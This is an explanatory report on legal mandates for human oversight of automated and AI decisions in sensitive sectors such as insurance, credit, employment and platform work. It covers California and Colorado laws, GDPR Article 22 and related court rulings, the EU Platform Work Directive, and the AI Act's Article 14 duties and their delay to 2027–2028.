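# Whether regulations will mandate human oversight of AI in sensitive sectors by 2030

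## What a human-oversight mandate is and what "by 2030" means

A human-oversight mandate is a binding legal duty that a person make, supervise or review decisions that involve an automated system. Such duties already exist in several legal systems, mainly for decisions about insurance, credit, employment and public benefits. As AI use has spread, lawmakers have been adding new duties and postponing others. The duties vary widely in how much they require of the person.

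When a doctor asks a health insurer to pay for an operation, the insurer's software may compare the patient's file with the insurer's criteria and recommend refusing the request as not medically necessary. The kind of mandate that applies determines what must happen next.

### One refusal, three kinds of rule

Under a **human-decision rule**, the recommendation has no effect until a person decides. California has such a rule for this case. *California SB 1120* (2024), reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide whether care is medically necessary, after considering the requesting doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances.

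Under a **supervision rule**, the insurer may send the refusal without anyone having read the file. The duty applies to the system as a whole, so a trained person must be able to monitor, override and stop it. The model is Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output in any particular case, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. At the insurer, such a supervisor might notice that refusals of one operation had tripled since a software update and suspend the tool, but could easily miss one wrong refusal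 among thousands.

However, Article 14 probably would not apply to this insurer. It covers only high-risk systems, which are those that either have a purpose on the Act's list of sensitive uses or play a safety role in a regulated product. For health insurance, the list includes risk assessment and pricing, but the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) exclude claims-management software. The list also includes software that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for health care services.

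Under a **review right**, the refusal takes effect, and a human may never look at the case unless the patient asks. Colorado passed a law of this kind in 2026. The Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, describes a right to request meaningful human review and reconsideration after an adverse outcome. According to the law firm Lathrop GPM's *Colorado enacts new law regulating automated decision making technology*, for a review to be meaningful, the reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, consider the relevant primary evidence, not default to the system's output, and have enough information to understand what the system is for and which factors drove the result. The right extends only as far as is "commercially reasonable".

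One law can combine these types. For instance, EU data protection law restricts solely automated decisions, meaning those in which no person plays a meaningful part. In most cases where it permits them, it gives the person affected a right to human intervention.

### In the loop and on the loop

Engineers, lawyers and military planners describe the human in these arrangements as "in the loop" or "on the loop". They use the terms loosely, and "in the loop" can mean anything from labelling training data to having a theoretical power to overrule a hiring tool. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace the spatial metaphor with a causal test.

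On their definition, a person is in the loop, acting as a gate, if the decision process cannot produce an effective output without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop, acting as a switch, if the process produces outputs by default but the person can step in to prevent, change or override them. In practice, if the machine's decision stands when the person does nothing, the person is on the loop rather than in it.

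The test draws a sharp line between two adjacent levels on a well-known scale of automation from 2000, which ranks systems by how much authority the machine has. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. Baum and Laux treat the move from 5 to 6 as a change in kind. In the insurer's case, a level 5 system would hold a refusal until a clinician approved it, while a level 6 system would send it at five o'clock unless a clinician objected. The level 6 system would not satisfy a rule like California's, which requires the clinician to make the determination, because failing to object doesn't count as making one.

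A human-decision rule puts a person in the loop, at least for the unfavourable decisions it covers, while a supervision rule puts a person on the loop. If a human-decision rule covers only refusals, approvals can still be automated. Review rights don't fit neatly into either category. Baum and Laux distinguish *synchronous* overseers, who can intervene before an output takes effect, from *asynchronous* ones, who check logs or audits afterwards and can correct only the system's future behaviour. (They add an *anticipatory* kind, who set limits in advance and revise them with experience.) A reviewer under Colorado's law also acts afterwards, but can reverse the individual decision. That is closer to on the loop than in it, except that somebody has to request the review.

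Having a human in the loop does not guarantee that the human does any good. A person whose sign-off is mandatory counts as in the loop however routine the sign-off becomes. This includes a clinician who clicks through three hundred refusals an hour, since no refusal takes effect without the click. Baum and Laux say such a person is not an overseer. They reserve that word for someone the organisation has systematically prepared to monitor the system consciously and intervene to reduce its risks substantially, and who is in a position to do so. They therefore argue that a well-run arrangement with a person on the loop may protect people better than a perfunctory approval step.

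*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human approval of every decision as the strongest but slowest form of control, which decays into rubber-stamping when the volume is high. On-the-loop monitoring is more efficient but depends on vigilance, which fades. The paper adds a position "over the loop", in which people set objectives and review aggregate performance. This scales well but detects harm to individuals late.

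### Who owes the duty

Most AI laws divide responsibility between two organisations. The provider, or developer, builds the system, or has it built, and puts it on the market. The deployer uses it in its own work. In the example, the software company is the provider and the insurer is the deployer.

The division matters most for supervision rules, because neither the provider nor the deployer can meet one alone. For example, the provider has to build a stop button, and the insurer using the system has to assign someone to press it. Article 14 therefore requires the provider to build oversight measures into the product where that is technically feasible, or to identify measures for the deployer to carry out. A human-decision rule like California's falls on the insurer, which has to employ or contract the clinicians.

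A deployer can also become a provider without writing any code. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), a legal commentary on the EU rules, gives the example of an organisation that repurposes a general-purpose AI tool for a high-risk task such as sifting CVs. A deployer becomes a provider too if it puts its own brand on another company's high-risk system. An insurer or employer that sets up its own agent from an off-the-shelf model may therefore take on a provider's heavier duties.

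### Which sectors are sensitive

A sensitive sector is a field in which decisions affect life, health, liberty, livelihood or basic services. The main ones are health care, insurance, credit, employment, education, public benefits, policing, justice and military force. No single statute covers them all, but legislators have drawn up similar lists. The EU's has eight areas, according to the National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission's Draft Guidelines*: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential public and private services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. Colorado's law, as summarized by the compliance vendor GLACIS, covers employment, housing, lending, health care, education, insurance and essential government services. Both laws cover employment, education, credit,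 insurance and public services. Neither list includes weapons, although terms such as "human in the loop" have an especially long history in the debate about them.

The European Commission's reasons for its list help to explain the overlap. Software that manages workers can determine their livelihoods and career prospects, and employers already hold most of the power in that relationship. A credit score often determines access to services that people need to take full part in society, such as housing, electricity and telecommunications. Errors in life and health insurance can lead to financial exclusion and serious harm to health. All three uses raise concerns about discrimination. In each, an institution makes a decision about someone who may have no alternative and usually cannot see how the software reached its result.

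Laws regulate only some of the AI tools used in a sensitive sector. In recruitment, the Commission's draft treats software that ranks applicants as high-risk but exempts software that schedules their interviews. Adding human review does not necessarily exempt a tool. The draft treats background-check software as high-risk even where a caseworker formally reviews each file, because in practice the risk score heavily influences who advances.

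### Enacted, in force, in application

A law is *enacted* when the legislature has passed it and any required signature has been given. It is *in force* once it has become part of the law, and *in application* when its duties bind the people it covers. In American states the last two usually coincide. For example, the governor of California signed SB 1120 on 28 September 2024. According to Fenwick's *California's SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*, it took effect on 1 January 2025.

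In the EU, a law can enter into force years before its requirements apply. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its provisions apply in stages, and as of December 2026 Article 14 does not yet bind anyone. Under the amending law of July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

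Guidance is not law at any of these stages. The European Commission states in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) that its guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. This matters in the insurer's case because the exclusion of claims software is the Commission's draft reading of the words "risk assessment and pricing". The Commission accepts that claims decisions may affect a person's enjoyment of health insurance, and a court could read the phrase more broadly.

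Companies need not follow technical standards, but the Act presumes that a high-risk system meets the requirements covered by any official harmonised standard it conforms to. A standard on oversight could therefore determine much of what Article 14 requires in practice. Only one of the standards for high-risk AI, on quality management, had been published by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

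### What would count as yes

On the weakest reading, any binding duty of human oversight of AI in one sensitive sector of one jurisdiction counts as a mandate. California has had one since SB 1120 took effect on 1 January 2025, as Open Minds reports in *California Requires AI-Assisted Medical Necessity Decisions To Be Supervised*. People in the EU also already have a right not to be subject to certain solely automated decisions, as Ireland's Data Protection Commission explains in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*.

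Stronger readings change one or more of those terms. One could require mandates in most jurisdictions, and the answer would then depend on how jurisdictions are counted, since an EU regulation binds 27 countries while an American state law binds one state. Another could require mandates in all sensitive sectors. California's statute covers very little of that range, because it governs findings of medical necessity and does not apply to hiring, lending or policing.

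The duty itself is the hardest term to define. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, criticize developers and commentators for invoking a "human in the loop" to suggest safety without specifying what the human does, much as companies use green language to make a product look better. A law can encourage the same practice if a formal signature is enough to comply. Other laws set a standard. The AI Act requires that people can "effectively" oversee a system, and Colorado's law lists what a reviewer must have and do. No statute can guarantee that reviewers will then catch the system's mistakes. Anyone can check the wording of a duty on a given day, but judging its effect requires evidence about how people behave.

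"By 2030" is ambiguous too, since it could mean before the year begins or before it ends. This report counts a mandate if it is binding and applies on 1 January 2030. A statute adopted in 2029 that starts to apply in 2031 does not count, and neither does a duty that applies in 2028 but ends in 2029. Official guidance does not count however closely companies follow it, because it is not binding.

Both starting dates for Article 14 fall before the test date, provided that the EU does not move them again. However, the amended Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market or in use when the requirements start to apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. On the test date, a benefits office could therefore still be running an older, unchanged system to which Article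 14 would not apply for another seven months.

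## EU data protection law and the directive on platform work

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. It binds private companies and most public bodies in every EU country, and it covers credit, insurance, employment, education and public benefits. The article does not mention AI, so it applies equally to a neural network and to a simple points formula. A separate directive sets a similar rule for police and prosecutors.

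Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company can try to avoid the rule by adding a human reviewer who changes nothing. Courts have made that harder since 2023, and a 2024 directive goes further for people who find work through apps. The EU institutions are now negotiating a proposal to loosen Article 22.

### Article 22 step by step

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to an automated decision only if the decision has legal effects or affects the person to a similar degree. Cancelling a contract or denying a statutory benefit has legal effects. Refusing a loan doesn't change the applicant's legal position, but the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention as examples of similarly significant effects.

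Article 22 also applies only if the refusal is based solely on automated processing. It would not apply if a loan officer had weighed the application and reached an independent view, even if the software had recommended refusal.

If both conditions hold, the lender may not decide in this way unless one of three exceptions applies:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the applicant.
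- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The applicant has given explicit consent.

Solely automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin, face a further restriction. They require either the person's explicit consent or a basis in a law that serves a substantial public interest, and in both cases suitable safeguards. This matters for life and health insurers, whose decisions often depend on medical data.

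A lender that relies on the contract or consent exception must give the applicant at least human intervention, a chance to express their point of view, and a way to contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, that law sets the safeguards, and Article 22 does not specify them.

Article 22 therefore combines two kinds of mandate. By default it works much like a human-decision rule, since a person must play a meaningful part before a refusal takes effect. When the contract or consent exception applies, it becomes a right to human review.

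Lawyers long disagreed about whether the default rule protects people who never invoke it, because the article is worded as a "right". The EU's Court of Justice settled the point in 2023, holding in the *SCHUFA* case (described below) that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which a company can breach even if nobody complains. Fines for a breach can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

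### Token human involvement

A company cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, according to joint guidelines that national data protection authorities revised in February 2018. Hiring someone to click "confirm" on every refusal would therefore not exempt the lender in the example. Under the guidelines, the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies the software's output without actually influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated.

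The guidelines are not binding, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view on 4 April 2023, when it ruled on drivers' claims against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software flagged signs of fraud. The company said that specialist employees had investigated each case, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court found that Uber had not explained well enough what those employees did or what qualified them to do it, and concluded that their part was little more than symbolic. In the parallel case, it ordered Ola to explain automated systems that included a score for the probability that a driver was committing fraud.

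The Uber ruling matters mainly because it required the company to show that human reviewers had made a difference to its decisions. Uber couldn't show this and lost, even though it could point to a team, a procedure and human names on the decisions. However, the ruling does not bind courts outside the Netherlands, and a company with better records of its reviewers' work might have won.

### Credit scores as decisions

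A second way to avoid Article 22 is to split the decision between two organisations, one that calculates a score and another that acts on it. The Court of Justice addressed this arrangement in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided on 7 December 2023. A bank in Germany had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a credit agency that estimates how likely people are to repay. She asked SCHUFA to explain the score. The agency disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision about her.

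The Court rejected that argument. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the organisation that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse consumer loans. On SCHUFA's reading, only the bank would have to give an explanation, which it usually could not do, even though the agency could. The Court left it to the German court to decide whether a German statute on credit scoring authorised the practice under the second exception.

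After this ruling, the agency is no longer protected by having a bank employee formally sign the refusal. The same reasoning could apply to a company that scores job applicants for employers, although the judgment concerned only credit. It is less clear when a bank draws "strongly" on a score. A bank that refuses nearly everyone below a cut-off plainly does, but one that treats the score as one of several factors may not.

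*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, concerned what people can find out about automated decisions. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her creditworthiness automatically and found it insufficient. She invoked Article 15 of the GDPR, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

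The Court held that the agency had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result could be enough. If the agency considered some of the information a trade secret, it had to give that information to the authority or court, which would weigh the two sides' interests. The Court tied this duty to Article 22's safeguards, since people can hardly contest a decision they don't understand.

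The two rulings share a limitation, because the GDPR guarantees this explanation only for decisions that fall under Article 22. An applicant who suspects that the human reviewer did nothing may therefore have to show that the decision was solely automated before learning how it was made. Regulators can demand a company's internal records, and courts can draw conclusions from a company's silence, as the Amsterdam court did. But someone has to bring the case, and the drivers had a trade union's support.

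### The Platform Work Directive

The EU has since adopted a more specific law for disputes like the one over Uber's drivers. Directive (EU) 2024/2831, the Platform Work Directive, covers companies that organise work through an app or website, such as ride-hailing, food delivery and online piecework. When the European Commission proposed the directive in 2021, it estimated that about 28 million people in the EU worked through such platforms. Its provisions on automated systems protect the genuinely self-employed as well as employees.

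These provisions cover decisions that an automated system takes *or supports*, whereas Article 22 covers only those based "solely" on automated processing. A platform therefore cannot avoid the directive's provisions by showing that a person also took part. Within this wider scope, the directive contains all three kinds of mandate.

The platform work directive requires platforms to oversee how automated decisions affect workers and to evaluate the effects at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved. Platforms must employ enough people with the competence, training and authority to do this, including the authority to override automated decisions. The directive also protects these people from dismissal or other penalties for doing this work. Training alone would not be enough, because an employee with the formal power to overrule a system may still fear the consequences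 of using it. If an evaluation reveals a high risk of discrimination, the platform must take steps that may include changing the system or switching it off.

The platform work directive requires a human being to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that is equally damaging. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, Uber could in principle have argued that automatic deactivation was necessary for its contracts with drivers, or that drivers had consented. The directive has no such exceptions. Platforms can still assign rides and set pay automatically, but they must supervise these decisions.

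Workers can also demand an explanation of any decision that an automated system made or supported, and can discuss it with a contact person at the platform. For the most serious decisions, such as suspending an account or refusing payment, the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. Workers can then ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to give a precise and substantiated written reply. The platform must correct any decision that infringed the worker's rights or, if that is no longer possible, pay compensation.

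An employee who clicks through a queue of suspensions might still satisfy the requirement that the decision be "taken by a human being", since the directive doesn't specify how long that person must spend on a case or what they must read. But the platform will have to give written reasons and defend them if challenged, so approving suspensions without review is riskier than it was for Uber.

Unlike the GDPR, which applies directly, a directive requires each member state to pass its own law. The deadline for this one was 2 December 2026. States often miss such deadlines, so the rule on suspensions may not yet apply in all 27 countries. Where a state is late, a driver generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company, although the Commission can take the state to court. The directive gives late states no extension, but a state that passed its law even two years late could still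 be applying the rule on 1 January 2030.

The bigger restriction is that the directive covers only digital labour platforms. If a warehouse uses software to decide whom to dismiss, its employees have to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, national employment law and eventually the AI Act, whose oversight duties the EU has delayed until December 2027.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. It would have rewritten the start of Article 22 so that a decision "may" be solely automated if one of the three existing exceptions applies. It would also have changed the contract exception, allowing a company to treat an automated decision as necessary even if a person could have made it.

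EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, opposed both changes. Its paper *Beyond Simplification* argues that the first would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions, and that the second would greatly expand companies' discretion. According to the paper, automated decisions could then become the default in employment, credit and access to services, with human intervention reduced to a formality.

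The first objection depends on how courts would read the new wording. Allowing automated decisions only in three cases forbids the same decisions as prohibiting them except in those cases. But courts tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly, and the Court of Justice relied on the present wording when it described Article 22 as a prohibition. The UK, which inherited the article when it left the EU, has already replaced it with a more permissive rule.

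The change to the contract exception would probably matter more. In a 2023 case about Meta's use of personal data, the Court read a similar "necessary for a contract" test strictly, asking whether the processing was objectively indispensable and whether workable, less intrusive alternatives existed. A lender with trained loan officers would struggle to pass that test, because the officers could make the decisions instead. Under the Commission's wording, having those officers would no longer count against the lender. Employers might gain even more than lenders, because the contract exception is often their best route to full automation. They can seldom rely on consent, since regulators rarely regard it as freely given when it comes from a job applicant or employee.

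Even so, the Commission's version would have kept the right to human intervention after a decision. In the loan example, the lender could more easily have refused an application without a person making the decision, but would still have had to provide human intervention if the applicant contested the refusal.

Business groups have supported the omnibus as a whole. In May 2026 the software industry association BSA and others published a *Joint Industry Statement* calling the package an important opportunity to deal with overlapping and often contradictory rules. They were worried about the direction of talks among member state governments in the Council of the EU. Both the Council and the European Parliament must agree before the proposal becomes law.

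### The Council's changing drafts

The Council at first rejected the Commission's proposed amendment to Article 22. Cyprus, which drafts the Council's compromises as holder of its rotating presidency, circulated the first one, the *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), on 20 February. The text dropped both the amendment and recital 38, the accompanying passage of the preamble, as EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* explains. The German news site netzpolitik.org also reported the deletion in *Datenschutz-Reform* (2026).

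Two months later, a milder version returned at the request of several governments. According to the Council of the EU's explanatory note of 17 April, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the new draft kept the prohibition, the wording of the three exceptions and the reference to a right. It moved the change to the contract exception into recital 38, which would state that an automated decision can count as necessary even if there are other ways to decide.

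The next draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (21 May 2026), adds in a recital that a company may automate a decision even if a human could take it. If several automated methods would work equally well, the company should use the least intrusive one. Under this recital, the company compares automated methods with each other, whereas under the stricter reading of "necessary" it also compares them with a human decision-maker.

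Moving the change into the preamble weakens it but still leaves it some effect. Recitals help courts interpret a law, but they cannot override its articles. A lender could cite recital 38 to defend a fully automated refusal, and a court could still find that the refusal was not "necessary" in the ordinary sense. The Commission's version would have left the court much less room to reach that finding.

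The amendment and the recital were unchanged in June, according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a note from the presidency. In it, the presidency responds to complaints that the compromise simplified too little by listing more than a dozen simplifications of data protection law, and Article 22 is not among them. The presidency also acknowledges that the lack of an impact assessment had made the proposal harder to examine. EDRi's *The digital omnibus is going on summer break, your rights are not* reports that a blocking minority led by Germany and Poland stopped the text at the end of June.

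The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026, under the Irish presidency, and announced it in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Two summaries, one by the technology lawyers' association SCL and the other White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, cover the definition of personal data, cookies and the reporting of security incidents. Neither mentions Article 22. They would probably have mentioned it if the Council had restored the Commission's full rewrite, so the milder version may have survived.

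The June draft is an imperfect guide to the October wording, however, because other parts of the text changed over the summer. In June the presidency left out a proposed article declaring that companies may have a legitimate interest in using personal data for AI. The October position contains such an article, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, which relies on the Austrian privacy group noyb.

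Article 22 could also protect fewer people without any change to its wording, because it applies only where the GDPR does, and the GDPR covers only personal data. Accounts of the October text differ on what would count as personal data. SCL reports that the text keeps the current definition and adds a provision on pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. The Paypers reports noyb's view that user IDs and similar identifiers would regularly fall outside the law. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) describes a middle position, in which the same data can be personal for one organisation but not for an independent recipient that has no realistic means of identifying anyone. A bank or employer that knows an applicant's name would gain little from this, but a company that scores people by code number alone might have a stronger argument that the GDPR does not cover its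 data.

Parliament had not adopted a position when the Council agreed its own, so talks between the two could not begin. Most members of Parliament's largest group, the centre-right European People's Party, have tended to favour looser digital rules, according to noyb's account in The Paypers. Centre-left members have defended the existing law, and far-right groups have increasingly opposed the proposals. Before the Council's agreement, the campaign group Liberties thought Parliament might be more willing than the Council to reduce protections. If so, the Commission's version of Article 22 could return in the negotiations even if the Council's text omits it.

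## The EU AI Act's oversight duties and their delay

Article 22 of the GDPR no longer applies once a person plays a meaningful part in a decision. The EU AI Act still covers such decisions, because its oversight duties depend on the system's purpose, regardless of how much a human contributes. Article 14 requires the provider to build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it, and Article 26 requires the deployer to appoint those people. Neither article requires a person to approve each decision. Both articles were due to apply to the listed sensitive uses from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force six days earlier postponed them.

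### Which systems are high-risk

A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its purpose. The product route covers AI that is itself a regulated product, such as diagnostic software sold as a medical device, and AI that is a safety part of a regulated product such as a lift. In both cases, the AI is high-risk only if an outside body must check that the product complies with safety law. The 2026 amendments narrowed this category. Software that only adds convenience or efficiency is no longer a safety part unless its failure would endanger health or safety, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, gives the example of software that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance, which could still count as a safety part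 if a fault might produce carbon monoxide.

The purpose route covers systems that the provider intends for a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment or credit scoring. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider whose marketing promotes a high-risk use would not avoid the classification by adding a disclaimer to its terms of service. Splitting a system into several harmless-looking modules would not avoid it either, because the Commission would assess the modules together, as it would AI agents that pass tasks to one another.

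Article 6(3) exempts some systems with a listed purpose because they have little influence on the outcome. The system must do at least one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for
- improve finished human work, for instance by flagging contradictions in a completed assessment
- detect patterns or deviations in past human decisions, such as a benefits office's eligibility checks
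- prepare for an assessment, for instance by finding the legal provisions that a benefits officer will need

The exemption never covers systems that profile people, which means automatically evaluating personal aspects such as health, reliability or economic situation. Providers decide for themselves whether a system qualifies, but they must document their reasons and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can overrule them and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

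In its draft, the European Commission reasons that software such as a background-check tool stays high-risk when a person reviews its results, because a reviewer cannot change what the system is for. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) describes the draft as saying that a system stays high-risk if the person "cannot in fact overturn the output". But under the draft's general rule, the system stays high-risk even if the person can overturn the output.

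The reviewer's actual power matters once the system has been classified, because Article 14 requires that overseers be able to override it. A bank that placed a powerless clerk between its software and its customers would therefore gain no exemption, and would breach its duty to appoint overseers with authority. Human involvement can still help a provider show that a tool only does preparatory work for a decision. For tools that detect deviations in past decisions, the draft also says that a proper human review requires the reviewer to reconsider the material behind the original assessment along with the software's result.

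These guidelines are not final. The Act required the Commission to issue them by 2 February 2026, but it published only a draft, on 19 May. According to Freshfields, the Commission still had to consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, and seek public comments again. On 12 November, Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still described the guidance as a draft. The Commission also plans separate guidelines on complying with the requirements for high-risk systems, and those guidelines should be more informative about Article 14.

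### What the provider has to build

Article 14 first requires that people be able to "effectively" oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. Oversight should prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality. Oversight measures must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting.

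Suppose a bank buys software to score consumer loan applicants. The software is high-risk because Annex III lists assessing creditworthiness, and it does not qualify for the exemption because it profiles applicants. Under the Commission's draft, a system that only set interest rates, detected fraud or scored companies would fall outside the creditworthiness entry. The software company must supply the system in a form that gives the bank's overseers five abilities, "as appropriate and proportionate".

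They must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies. The provider would need to tell the bank, for example, if scores were less accurate for applicants with short credit histories. It might also supply a dashboard that shows sudden rises in refusals.

Overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias. This is the least demanding of the five clauses, because people can be aware of a bias and still be subject to it. A cautious provider could design the screen so that loan officers record their own view of an application before seeing the score, but the Act does not require this.

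Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to interpret the output correctly. An overseer can learn little from a credit score of 540 without knowing the estimated probability of default, the factors that lowered the score and how uncertain the estimate is.

Overseers must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular case, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The bank's software would need a function for replacing a result, and the bank's other systems would have to accept the change. An override would achieve little if the original score stayed in the customer's file, where the next automated check would read it.

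Finally, they must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it "in a safe state". A machine would usually stop moving, while a lender might hold new applications for a human decision instead of refusing them automatically.

None of these clauses requires a person to look at each application. Under Article 14, the bank could let the software refuse thousands of loans overnight, as long as suitable staff could monitor it, reverse its results and stop it. Bauer also distinguishes between requiring a human to be present and requiring that a human be able to override the system. Article 22 of the GDPR might still forbid the overnight refusals.

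### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 comes closest to requiring a human decision in the case of remote biometric identification, which means recognising people, typically at a distance, by comparing their faces or other physical traits with a database. If such a system identifies someone, the deployer may not act on the match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. For example, a security firm whose cameras matched a visitor to a watch list would need two employees to confirm the match before turning the visitor away.

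The rule does not cover biometric verification, which only confirms that people are who they say they are. For example, it does not cover an airport gate that compares a traveller's face with their passport photo. Under the Commission's draft, the same gate would count as remote identification if it also compared the face with a criminal database.

The two-person check does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if the check is disproportionate under EU or national law. This exception is large because police and border authorities are among the most important users of this technology. It lets national legislators remove the safeguard where a false match may lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

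A narrow rule in Article 5 of the Act offers some protection there. Unlike Article 14, it is already binding, having applied since 2 February 2025. It prohibits the police from using live remote identification in public places except for a few purposes, such as searching for missing people or preventing a terrorist attack. A judge or independent authority must normally authorise each use in advance, but in urgent cases the police may start first and request authorisation within 24 hours. Even with authorisation, they may not base a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone solely on the system's output.

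### What the deployer has to do

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Deployers remain free to organise their own staff, so the bank in the example could appoint a few senior credit officers to monitor the scoring software and let branch staff refer doubtful cases to them. A junior employee who needed a manager's permission to change a score would probably not have enough authority. An officer with the authority but 400 files to clear by the evening would arguably lack support.

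The bank must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and suspend its use if the bank has reason to think that the system presents a serious risk. It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, and tell applicants that it uses the system in decisions about them. Before first using the system, the bank must assess its effects on fundamental rights and describe in that assessment how human oversight will work. The Act lets banks meet part of the monitoring duty by complying with the internal control rules that financial law already imposes on them. A refused applicant can ask the bank to explain the system's role in the decision, but the AI Act does not entitle the applicant to have a person reconsider the decision.

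A regulator seeking evidence could ask the software company for the technical documentation, the instructions for use and the tests of the override function. It could ask the bank for the overseers' names and job descriptions, their training records, the rights assessment and the logs. In Germany, the financial regulator BaFin would do this in a bank's case, while the Federal Network Agency coordinates supervision of the Act in general.

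The records would be easier to check than the oversight itself. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, argues that a regulator can see that a company assigned and trained someone, but that this is a poor guide to whether the person could catch an error. Override rates are also a poor guide. If the bank's officers changed two refusals out of 10,000, the software might be very accurate, or the officers might not be reading the files. A regulator could learn more by asking whether the bank had ever tested its officers with files containing known errors, although the Act doesn't expressly require this.

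If the bank in the example bought scores instead of software, the duty to appoint overseers would fall on the credit agency that sold them. The Commission's draft treats an agency that runs a scoring system and sells the results as the system's deployer, even though a lender uses the scores to make decisions. The agency's staff could correct a score, but the bank would decide on the loan, and the bank employees who refused it might have no duties under Article 26. The *SCHUFA* judgment deals with a similar split under the GDPR.

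### How the duties came to be delayed

The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, in a part of its digital package that moved separately from the plan to rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR. The resulting law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, as the National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It moved the start of the high-risk rules as follows:

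| Systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed sensitive uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The law's preamble gives two reasons for the delay, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026): technical standards were late, and member states were slow to set up supervisory authorities. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, then extended it to August 2025, but the standards bodies missed both dates, according to the European Parliament's research service.

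The Commission's late guidelines also contributed to the delay. *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, links the amendment's quick passage to the missing guidelines. It also reports that more than 110 EU-based businesses supported a two-year pause. The amendment gave supporters of the pause less than they wanted.

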